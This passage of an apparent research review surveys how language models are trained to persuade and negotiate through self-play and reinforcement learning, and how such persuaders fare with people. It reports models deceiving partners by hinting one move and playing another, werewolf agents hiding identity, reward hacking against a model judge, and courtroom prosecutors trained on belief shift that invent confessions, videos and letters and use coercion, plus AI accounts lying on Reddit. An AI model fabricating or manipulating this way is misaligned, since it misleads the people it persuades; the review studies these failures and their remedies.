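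The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because current models don't need ten rounds of training to follow such rules. Even in 2024, untrained GPT-4 scored 4.3 playing with itself in the original game and 8.8 in the cooperative one. Liao and colleagues also started from a GPT-3.5 that had already learned from successful games. Two rounds of self-play then raised its cooperative score with people only from 11.0 to 11.7, and a third round lowered it to 10.5. A developer starting with a capable model today would probably see results closer to these.

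### One model in every role

When one model plays both sides of a competitive game, the same weights have to learn opposite goals. This can destabilize training, especially if one role is easier. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player has an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the results for each role in each game, and subtracts it from the reward:

advantage = result − average result for this game and role.

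If the first player averages 0.3 and the second −0.3, subtracting these averages gives the first player 0.7 for a win and the second 1.3. When Liu and colleagues left out this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it answered with little more than the word "bet".

Conversations are harder to handle this way because the roles differ in every scenario. In OMAR, Jiang and colleagues have one model play all the participants. The model writes everyone's next messages at the same time and adds them to the shared conversation. Comparing a buyer's score with a seller's would mean little, so the researchers use PPO, which uses a second network to predict the final score.

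OMAR assigns credit in two stages. The first treats each turn as a single step. A turn earns the change in the predicted score that follows it, plus a discounted share of the later changes. Here is an invented example with a discount of 0.9:

| Turn | Predicted score | Next prediction | Change | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | +2 | 2 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 3.53 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 |
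| 3 | 5 | 8 (the actual score) | +3 | 3 |

The second stage assigns each turn's credit as a reward at the turn's last word, then spreads it over the words of that turn by the same method. Ordinary PPO treats the conversation as one long string of words, and its estimates become noisier as the string grows.

Rewarding each turn separately also helps against reward hacking. GPT-5 checks whether each message sounds natural, shows some reasoning, has the right format and avoids faults such as repeating the instructions. If a message fails, its turn gets zero reward, even if the conversation ended well. Jiang and colleagues also stop training when many messages fail this check or when the model's word choices become steadily more random.

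Measuring progress is difficult because two characters with opposing goals can't both keep doing better. The researchers therefore had the trained model talk to the untrained original in 100 conversations. GPT-5 rated the trained model moderately higher on the qualities in the reward. The lead was larger on five qualities outside the reward, including empathy, persuasion and willingness to compromise. The trained model also did better than a model trained with Sotopia-RL when both faced the same partner.

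However, GPT-5 supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so the model may only have learned to produce what GPT-5 scores highly. One of the skills GPT-5 rated was the use of promises. In one example, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow. The conversation ends before then, so the model never has to keep the promise or deal with friends who remember that it was broken.

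In Werewolf the rules decide who wins, so the outcome depends less on a judge's taste. Werewolves who survived to the end hid their identity in 59% of cases and manipulated votes in 43%, compared with 35% and 26% for those who were voted out. Deception therefore seems to help werewolves survive, although survivors also had more time to deceive. These figures compare survivors with werewolves who were voted out, not trained models with untrained ones.

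### Leading a frozen copy

*GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a frozen copy of itself. The two play rock-paper-scissors, a pricing game in which the company with the lower price takes the whole market, and a negotiation between a buyer and a seller over quantity and price. In each game, the players talk before they act.

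The researchers tried three training methods. GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO) both start by copying a conversation at one turn, having the model write several messages, and playing each version to the end. DPO then compares the messages in pairs and makes the model more likely to write the one that led to the better result. The third method trains the model to imitate its most successful games.

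| Game and measure | Untrained | GRPO | DPO | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock-paper-scissors: games won | 31% | 73% | 71% | 51% |
| Pricing: profit, where 0.5 is perfect cooperation and 1 a full monopoly | −0.12 | 0.22 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Bargaining: share of the gains from the deal | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.34 |

The trained model won 73% of its rock-paper-scissors games, which no strategy could do against a partner that chose at random. It won that often by influencing its partner's choices, hinting at one move and then playing another. In the pricing game, the DPO version argued for high prices and then set a lower one. These tactics keep working because the partner is frozen, whereas one that learned from experience would stop acting on such messages.

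The training encouraged this kind of influence. Besides the result of the game, the model earned a reward for "leverage", defined as the best average score anyone could get against the partner's likely next move. Suppose a win is worth 2 points and a draw 1. If the partner chooses at random, leverage is 1. If the conversation makes the partner 80% likely to play rock and 10% likely to play each of the others, the best reply is paper, and leverage is

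0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.7.

Conchello Vendrell and colleagues had also tried rewarding the model for predicting its partner's move. They tested both rewards in a version of the game in which the trained model couldn't play paper:

| Training | Games won |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17% |
| Reward for the result only | 42% |
| Also for predicting the partner | 21% |
| Also for leverage | 56% |

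The model with the leverage reward won the most games, but it predicted its partner slightly worse than the untrained model did. The predictions are approximate because the researchers asked for them without letting the model reason first. Still, the result matters for adaptability within a conversation, because a model can learn to steer one particular partner without learning to predict partners in general.

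### Opponents that train too

An opponent that is also being trained can learn to resist tactics that used to work on it. In *Battling against Tough Resister*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a persuader and a resister against each other in a system called GAIA. They trained only two small planners, which choose each side's next move, while a general-purpose model writes the messages. In price negotiations, the persuader's planner has 11 moves, such as asking about the product or proposing a price. The resister's has 8, such as criticizing the item or stalling for time. Before the persuader chooses, a language model infers the resister's emotion, goal and likely next action.

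The persuader earns a reward for success and loses 1 point for failure and 0.1 for every turn. The resister's reward is the negative of the persuader's. The persuader also faces resisters with different levels of skill, which the researchers made by saving the resister's planner at several stages of its earlier supervised training. The model that writes the resister's messages also takes on different personalities.

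Training stops near a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. For a small tolerance ε, the equilibrium strategies a\* and b\* must satisfy

V(a, b\*) − ε ≤ V(a\*, b\*) ≤ V(a\*, b) + ε

for all other strategies a and b. To check this, the researchers freeze the resister and train the persuader a little longer, then do the reverse. If neither gains more than ε, they stop. This is a sensible stopping rule, but a failure to improve in a short extra training run doesn't prove that no better strategy exists.

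They also removed parts of the system one at a time to see how much each contributed to the success rate.

| Version | Price negotiation | Talking people out of hateful views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 69.3% | 64.3% |
| Resister has no planner | 63.6% | 59.2% |
| No inference about the resister's mind | 66.1% | 62.6% |
| One resister instead of a pool | 66.5% | 63.3% |
| No equilibrium check | 67.2% | 62.0% |

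The learning opponent mattered most. Variety among the partners also helped, but less. Wang and colleagues offer a proof that a more diverse pool raises the persuader's guaranteed result, but the proof assumes that this result is proportional to the pool's diversity, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiment is better evidence, and it also suggests that thinking about the partner's state of mind adds two or three percentage points, a small benefit from adapting within the conversation.

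Reversing the sign of the reward turns any conversation into a zero-sum game, even if it wouldn't otherwise be one. GAIA's seller gains when the negotiation fails or drags on, whereas a real seller usually wants to sell the item quickly. Practice with such a stubborn partner may make a persuader robust, but it may also teach the persuader to keep pushing when a fair offer would have led to an agreement.

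Two models can also train together without competing. In *Joint Training Optimization*, Wu and Hicke trained a simulated doctor and patient so that the patient would disclose a chosen amount of information. In principle, this method could give a persuader partners who are as open as the developer wants. Several training rounds came closer to the target than the baseline did, but the results were noisy and the samples were small. The developer also picks the target, so a patient that hits it isn't necessarily realistic.

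### Three tests of adaptability

A model has learned something general if it does well with partners it didn't practise with, on tasks it didn't practise, and with people. Few projects have tested models in all three ways.

| Study | New partners | New tasks | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liao and colleagues | Failed with GPT-4 in the strictly competitive game | Not reported | More deals, but not better ones |
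| Jiang and colleagues (OMAR) | Only the untrained original | Not reported | Not reported |
| Conchello Vendrell and colleagues (GameTalk) | Not tested | Not reported | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues (GAIA) | Passed with simulated resisters | Not reported | A small lead |
| Liu and colleagues (SPIRAL) | Passed with Gemini 2.0 Flash | Passed, though later gains were smaller | Not reported |

### New partners

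PROBE-RPO's persuader and Cheng and You's persuader both passed this test, though Cheng and You's passed only narrowly with one of its two new listeners. GAIA faced simulated listeners with three levels of resistance. The comparison here is with TRIP, an earlier method that trains a planner with a varied pool of simulated users who don't learn.

| Resister | TRIP | GAIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 57.7% | 60.3% |
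| Medium | 51.9% | 55.8% |
| Tough | 44.1% | 49.2% |

GAIA's lead grows as the resister gets stronger, which fits the idea that training against a learning opponent prepares a persuader for hard cases. However, "tough" here describes a planner that is good at predicting the moves in a set of recorded conversations, and such a planner may not behave like a stubborn person. A language model also generates every resister's replies.

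SPIRAL trained a model only through self-play, then tested it against Gemini 2.0 Flash in six different games. The model's average win rate rose from 18.7% before training to 59.5% after. But training started from a "base" model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, and the ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without any of this game training. In negotiation, the training game that depends most on conversation, the self-play model won 33% of its games, compared with 46% for the instruction-tuned one. Most of the gain could therefore come from learning to follow the rules and formats of games, as in the GPT-3.5 experiment.

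### New tasks

Liu and colleagues also gave their models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge that were not part of the training. Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0% to 44.5%, while fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%. An instruction-tuned Llama model gained 2 points from self-play.

They suggest that games teach general habits, such as going through the possible cases one by one. GPT-4.1 identified this habit in 72% of game transcripts and 71% of mathematics solutions from late in training. The similar figures don't show that the habit came from the games, since working through cases is a normal way to solve mathematics problems.

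Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, later ran SPIRAL's published code on the same base model and found no gain on AMC-23, a set of competition problems. The trained model scored 45% and the untrained one 50%, whereas the original experiment had found a rise from 42% to 62%. One small test doesn't overturn the original result, but it suggests that the gain depends on the details of training and testing. Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning can't distinguish a useful habit, such as comparing expected values, from a rule like "King beats Queen" that is useless outside poker. They therefore had GPT-4 rate the reasoning as well, and their model scored 60% on AMC-23.

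*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated self-play from imitation by first training four models to imitate a stronger model playing SPIRAL's three games, then adding self-play on the same games.

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 43.1% | 42.7% | 42.9% |
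| GLM-4, 9 billion weights | 54.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% |

The scores are averages over 13 reasoning tests. Self-play added between 0.2 and 1.9 points, far less than imitation added for three of the models. Most of the gain didn't require games, since Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.8% when it instead imitated the stronger model's answers to ordinary reasoning problems.

Training on more varied games did help. Li and colleagues had a language model invent 26 new games and checked each by having a second model program it independently from the same description. With the amount of training data fixed, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average benchmark score from 59.1% to 63.5%. By analogy, a model trained to persuade might learn more from a wide range of scenarios than from many more conversations about the same few. But the benchmarks don't test persuasion, so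 better mathematics scores aren't evidence that a model has become a more adaptable persuader.

### People

Testing with people is most important when a model has judged the work of another model. OMAR used GPT-5 both to provide the reward and to evaluate the results. GAIA has a similar problem in its conversations about hate speech, because it uses the same automatic measure of hatefulness in both the reward and the final results. A critic model also decides whether the persuader succeeded.

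For price negotiations, Wang and colleagues tested GAIA with people. Five annotators, who weren't spending their own money, talked to GAIA and two earlier systems, and five others read the conversations and judged whether the persuasion had worked. GAIA succeeded in 59% of them, TRIP in 54% and the third system in 48%. The test set has 188 cases, so GAIA's lead over TRIP is about nine conversations and could easily be chance.

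Liao and colleagues ran the stronger test, because their volunteers earned more when they scored more points. It showed how much the model's apparent skill depended on playing with a copy of itself. In the cooperative game, the trained model reached a deal in 91% of games with its copy but in only 64% of games with people. Some of the failures were human mistakes, and some happened because people didn't read the model's longest messages to the end. Self-play had made the conversations in this game much longer, which wasn't a problem in training because the other player was a model that processed every word.

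## Whether the gains carry over to people

Researchers have trained persuaders on simulated listeners but have rarely tested them with real people. The negotiation experiments had mixed results with people. In the largest field test, at Baidu, sales rose slightly, and Li and colleagues report that 5.82% of customers showed an intention to buy, up from 4.53%. But those conversations averaged about two turns, which left little room for the longer exchanges the seller had practised, and the new system also handled speech differently.

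*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) tested an agent that asks for charitable donations. The agent did best on every measure with both simulated users and people, but its advantage was clearer in simulation. It was especially good with sceptics, and half the simulated users were unfriendly, a larger share than among the people. A simulation can therefore exaggerate a gain if its mix of users is unrepresentative, even if each simulated user is realistic.

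### When simulated and real listeners disagree

In one case, the ranking of the persuaders reversed. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator that has to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire reaches them. At every turn, a selector reads the resident's latest messages and picks a style, such as empathetic or directive, and GPT-4o-mini writes the message in that style. The selector learned from earlier conversations in which people played the operator and experimenters chose the residents' lines. The researchers compared this operator with GPT-4o-mini alone and with a version that looked up examples from the same conversations. The table gives the share of residents who agreed to leave, averaged over nine characters.

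| Operator | Simulated residents | People playing residents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81% | 74% |
| With examples | 78% | 68% |
| With the trained selector | 63% | 79% |

The selector failed in all three conversations with a simulated resident called Mary, but succeeded in seven of eight when people played her. A developer who tested only with simulated residents would have dropped it. The numbers are small, however. With people, the selector succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations and GPT-4o-mini alone in 42, so the experiment is weak evidence that the selector helps. It is better evidence that this simulator was a poor guide to choosing an operator. The people were also only playing residents, and their own homes were not at risk.

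A larger experiment isolated the effect of the training partner, although it involved helpful assistants rather than persuaders. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was an ordinary model instructed to act like a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real users had sent to chatbots.

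The researchers then asked 283 people to compare the assistants. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58% of the time. The assistant trained with the role-playing model had earned steadily higher rewards from that model during training, so its rewards did not indicate whether people would prefer it.

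Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-player more realistic. They compared the results on a benchmark built from real users' requests, with other models as judges.

| Training partner | Wins against the untrained assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Role-playing model | 55% |
| Role-playing model, with a real user's first message | 60% |
| Role-playing model, with a persona | 61% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68% |

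Personas helped but did not close the gap. A larger role-playing model, with 32 billion parameters, gave no clear improvement, but a fine-tuned simulator of the same size raised the last figure to 75%. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* similarly reports that more capable models aren't necessarily more faithful simulators, and that simulated users consistently give more positive feedback than people do.

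The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing and editing. It made no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where the right answer doesn't depend on the user. Persuasion is much more like writing and editing, so I would be surprised if the choice of simulator didn't matter there too, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment with models trained to persuade.

Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing models scored much worse when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with the role-playing models. Before paying for a trial with people, a developer could test a persuader on a simulator it wasn't trained with and treat a large drop in score as a warning sign.

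### Learning from conversations with people

The alternative is to learn from people directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

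The researchers used the early conversations to build persuaders in two ways. The first was to fine-tune models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's view would move. At each turn, the persuader wrote 12 possible replies (20 in the last experiment), the reward model scored them, and the software sent the highest-scoring one. This method selected replies without changing the persuader's weights, so it wasn't reinforcement learning. But the reward model was trained on changes in real people's opinions, which simulated listeners can't provide.

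| Method | Models | Added persuasion, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | Llama 3.1, 8 and 405 billion weights | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Reward model | Llama 3.1, 8 and 405 billion weights | 2.32 |
| Reward model | Leading commercial models, second experiment | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Reward model | Leading commercial models, third experiment | 0.80 |

The reward model raised the small Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. The Llama was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Anyone with a good reward model could make a model that runs on a laptop similarly persuasive.

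Imitation added almost nothing, although it had produced large gains with simulated listeners. One possible reason is that some participants were easy to persuade. Also, these Llama models had already learned to converse from 100,000 of UltraChat's synthetic conversations, whereas some of the small models in the earlier experiments were learning basic skills. Synthetic conversations may be good enough for teaching a model to converse, even if further gains in persuading people require data from people.

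Averaged over both experiments, the reward model made the commercial models 0.63 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because these models write such similar replies each time that picking the best one makes little difference. The developers' own training made a larger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, though both are thought to be the same size. By the researchers' estimate, training a model with ten times as much computation adds only 1.6 points. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what changed between the versions, so we can't attribute the improvement to roleplay or any other method.

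Tailoring messages to what the persuader knew about the participant in advance had little effect. The researchers gave some persuaders the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases age, education, party and other details. They also trained some models and reward models on such information. Overall, tailoring added 0.43 points, and no version added more than one point. The experiments don't show that adapting within a conversation is useless, because every persuader could read the participant's replies and respond to them.

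Results from human participants raise doubts about one popular way of adapting to listeners, drawing out their views before arguing. Researchers randomly assigned each persuader one of eight instructions. The instruction to use this approach, based on a technique called deep canvassing, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. But PROBE-RPO's persuader learned to open most conversations by asking about the listener's concerns. That may suit a listener with a hidden objection to a concrete request better than a stranger with an opinion on housing policy, but it may also be a habit that only simulated listeners reward.

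### More claims, and more false ones

The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the differences in persuasiveness among all the conditions in the study.

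Many of the claims were wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 466,769 of them for accuracy, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. The changes that made models more persuasive usually lowered that share:

- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.
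- The same version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version.
- The reward model lowered the Llama models' share by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation, which didn't make them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9.

In the first of these cases, a participant would have read roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

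The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but not more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that inaccurate ones helped. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of true ones. These results are somewhat reassuring, because they suggest that a model could stop fabricating without becoming much less persuasive. However, rewarding it for shifting beliefs doesn't encourage it to stop. In the conversations that the researchers' analysis identified as most persuasive, which moved people by 15.9 points, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

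### AI against expert persuaders

A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compares models with skilled people in four experiments. These included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on ten UK policy issues. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

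The debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead, in points |
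| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten issues and in 45 of 49 groups of listeners, and no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

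For the coaching, the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. They afterwards wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could be chance. (The 4.1-point lead comes from a comparison within the second experiment. The equivalent figure before coaching is 6.0.)

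The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, whereas the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers then held the AI to similar lengths and delays, its lead over the debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and listeners' ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. The researchers changed speed and length together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

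As in the 2025 experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion well for both people and AI. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Listeners' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 7 pence.

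Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked people about the same policy issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. When people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

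The comparison measures what leading models can do now, and it doesn't isolate the effect of roleplay training. The persuaders were general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers gave them no special training in persuasion but told them to use the strategy that had worked best in 2025. The results set a high baseline for persuaders trained by roleplay, because a leading model with good instructions already beats professionals in this setting.

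### Influence outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for AI's influence in politics and on social media and found almost none, which is surprising if AI can beat champion debaters. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. The first five foreign influence operations that OpenAI described in its reports gained no traction with real audiences, and many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

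Tadepalli attributes the gap to experimental conditions. Participants have agreed to pay attention to long messages and probably don't hold their views very strongly, while a real canvasser has to get people to listen in the first place. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that winning attention is harder than persuading someone who is already listening. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful saving for a campaign but not a revolutionary one.

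The evidence from the midterms varies in quality. Advertisements are a poor test of conversational persuasion, since the 2025 experiments found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Polls can also miss for many reasons. The reply rate is more informative, because it can be combined with the experimental results. Suppose a campaign texts 10,000 voters and 170 reply. If those 170 moved as far as the participants who talked with an AI in 2026, the average view among all 10,000 would shift by

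170 × 12.9 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.2 points.

If the effect then faded as it did in the follow-up, about 0.03 points would remain after several months. So the experiments can accurately measure what happens in a conversation even if AI has no visible effect on an election.

The best evidence that experiments might understate the danger comes from Reddit, where researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the ChangeMyView forum. The accounts reportedly changed minds more often than 98% of real users. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organization Forethought, contrasts this with OpenAI's own test, in which raters put the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts lied about who they were, and one claimed to be a rape victim. Most laboratories wouldn't allow this kind of lying, which a malicious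 user would be willing to do. Still, people post on ChangeMyView to hear opposing arguments, so the accounts didn't have to compete for attention.

Despite this evidence, Linch places current AI between the median person and the median professional in persuasion, because Linch gives more weight to AI's apparently small influence in the world than to the experiments. The estimate covers a much broader set of skills than changing an opinion in one conversation, including building relationships, shaping what people want and persuading the masses. Linch also points out that the donation experiment involved only fractions of a pound.

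The argument about attention is weakest when people start the conversation themselves, because the chatbot doesn't have to win their attention first. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, expects little effect on election results in the near future but worries about a steady erosion of trust in institutions. The follow-up showed that the effects of a single conversation fade, but researchers have not yet established whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

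## When rewarding belief change teaches fabrication and pressure

In the experiments with people, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made their claims less accurate. Few of those changes involved training with a reward for belief shift, so they can't show what models learn from such a reward. The courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues can show this, because each case has a fixed, numbered list of evidence from a real trial, and an auditor can compare everything the prosecutor says with that list.

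### What the prosecutors learned

Only the prosecutor sees the list. After each of the prosecutor's three messages, the juror estimates the probability of guilt and explains its remaining doubts. A neutral juror starts at 50%, while a stubborn one starts at 10% and is instructed to demand overwhelming proof. The researchers trained Qwen3 prosecutors with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps using GRPO, then tested them on 100 held-out cases.

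A claim counts as fabricated if it adds a specific, checkable fact, such as a named witness, a document or a date, that is not on the list. Distorting real evidence counts separately, as misrepresentation. Drawing a far-fetched conclusion from real evidence counts as neither.

With the stubborn juror, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. A shift of 0.86 leaves this juror 96% sure of guilt, and the reward did not depend on whether the defendant was actually guilty. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end of training, the smaller model fabricated at least one claim in 73% of games when trained with the neutral juror and in nearly all games when trained with the stubborn one.

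In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The prosecutor began with mostly real evidence, including a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed. The juror moved to 45% but pointed out that there was no confession or eyewitness to the theft. In its next message, the prosecutor produced a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a public house, timed to the minute. Neither was on the list, and the video could not have existed because the trial records end in 1913.

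Many developers want models to adapt like this within a conversation. The juror stated its objection and the prosecutor answered it, but the reward was the same whether the prosecutor invented a confession or found one.

The set-up made fabrication unusually easy. The prosecutor was told to be honest, but the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and there was no defence lawyer to object to the video. A more suspicious juror might have taught the models to fabricate less, or more plausibly. Still, many real listeners can't easily check what they hear either. A patient, for example, can't look up a clinical trial in the middle of a conversation.

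The fabrication also spread to two tasks that weren't part of the courtroom training. In one, a seller who knows five facts about a house tries to get a buyer to view it. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. Both models fabricated substantially more on these tasks after the training, and the larger model's fabrications more than doubled.

### Which tactics moved the juror

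The auditor looked for 42 persuasion strategies. The researchers class 31 of them as aligned and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned ones either distort the facts or coerce the listener. "Belief coercion", for example, means dictating the juror's conclusion, as when a prosecutor announces that the probability of guilt is now over 90%.

The researchers analysed 8,800 conversations to see which strategies were associated with larger belief shifts, adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest associations, and training had increased all three. But logical argument and anchoring, which both count as aligned, were also associated with larger shifts. The prosecutors therefore had honest ways to raise their reward, but the reward did not favour these over dishonest ones.

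These are correlations, and in some cases the causation may be reversed. For example, a prosecutor may be more likely to declare guilt 90% certain when the juror is already close to convicting.

The classification also counts many pressure tactics as aligned, including setting a short deadline, creating a sense of shortage, and using guilt or fear. This auditor could fail to flag a doctor model that frightened a patient into deciding the same day.

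### Lying or failing to notice

Wei and colleagues tested whether a model that fabricated claims recognized that they had no support. They collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training, then showed each version of the model the real evidence and asked whether each claim was true. They asked outright in one test, and in the other they replayed the trial until just before the fabrication and had the judge interrupt with the question.

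Later fabrications were easier to recognize, which fits the move from small embellishments to invented surveillance videos. But later versions of the model were worse than earlier ones at recognizing any given set of claims. All versions made more mistakes when they were back in the prosecutor's role.

The researchers conclude that models sometimes fabricate without noticing, rather than lying deliberately. That is plausible, but the test has two weaknesses. First, it used only false claims, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" would appear to have lost the ability to tell true from false. Second, a model playing a prosecutor may still be acting the role when it calls its own invention true in the middle of a trial.

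### Instructions and clean examples

The simplest remedy was to put definitions of all 42 strategies in the prosecutor's instructions and forbid the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this cut the number of misaligned strategies per game by only 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger.

For the next remedy, the researchers generated conversations, kept 614 in which the auditor found no misconduct, and fine-tuned the prosecutors to imitate them. Misaligned strategies fell by 19% and 27% when the prosecutors had written the examples themselves, and by 45% and 16% when GPT-5.4-mini had written them.

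With either remedy, the models returned to misaligned strategies soon after training for belief shift began, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better aligned.

One model playing a prosecutor listed the forbidden strategies, including fabrication, in its private reasoning, promised to avoid them, and a few lines later invented a letter. It dated the letter 1 November 1849 but said it was written a week before an assault that happened on 3 November. It also described the letter as a threat by the defendant, but the text it quoted was a warning addressed to him.

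### A penalty for misconduct

The third remedy changed the reward itself:

reward = belief shift + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies.

Excluding the format score, a prosecutor that moves the juror by 0.80 using three misaligned strategies earns 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10, while one that moves the juror by 0.30 using none earns 0.30. The table shows the results after 200 steps, with the 4-billion-weight model first and the 8-billion-weight model second.

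| Training with the penalty | Change in misaligned strategies per game | Change in belief shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions only | −57%, −55% | +27%, +26% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −72%, −61% | +31%, +49% |

The penalty worked far better than instructions or examples alone, but it made training less effective at increasing persuasiveness. Without it, training had raised the belief shift by about 76% and 132%. Good examples reduced this loss, especially for the larger model, probably because they showed it honest arguments that it would rarely have tried unprompted. With both the penalty and good examples, the small prosecutors balanced persuasiveness and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did in the same courtroom.

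In the case of the sailor's bag, real evidence was enough for a prosecutor trained this way to persuade the juror. The prosecutor relied on the constable's discovery, the locked room and the two men's false denials. The juror's belief in guilt was 35% after the first message and 82% after the second, and the juror voted to convict.

Most of the improvement came from less coercion, while distortion of the facts was harder to remove. The formula may be partly responsible, because it penalizes each kind of misconduct only once. Six invented exhibits incur the same 0.3 penalty as one, and a prosecutor that has already invented a witness loses nothing more by inventing a document. Penalizing each false claim would fix this, but the researchers didn't test it.

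### Why better detection did not help

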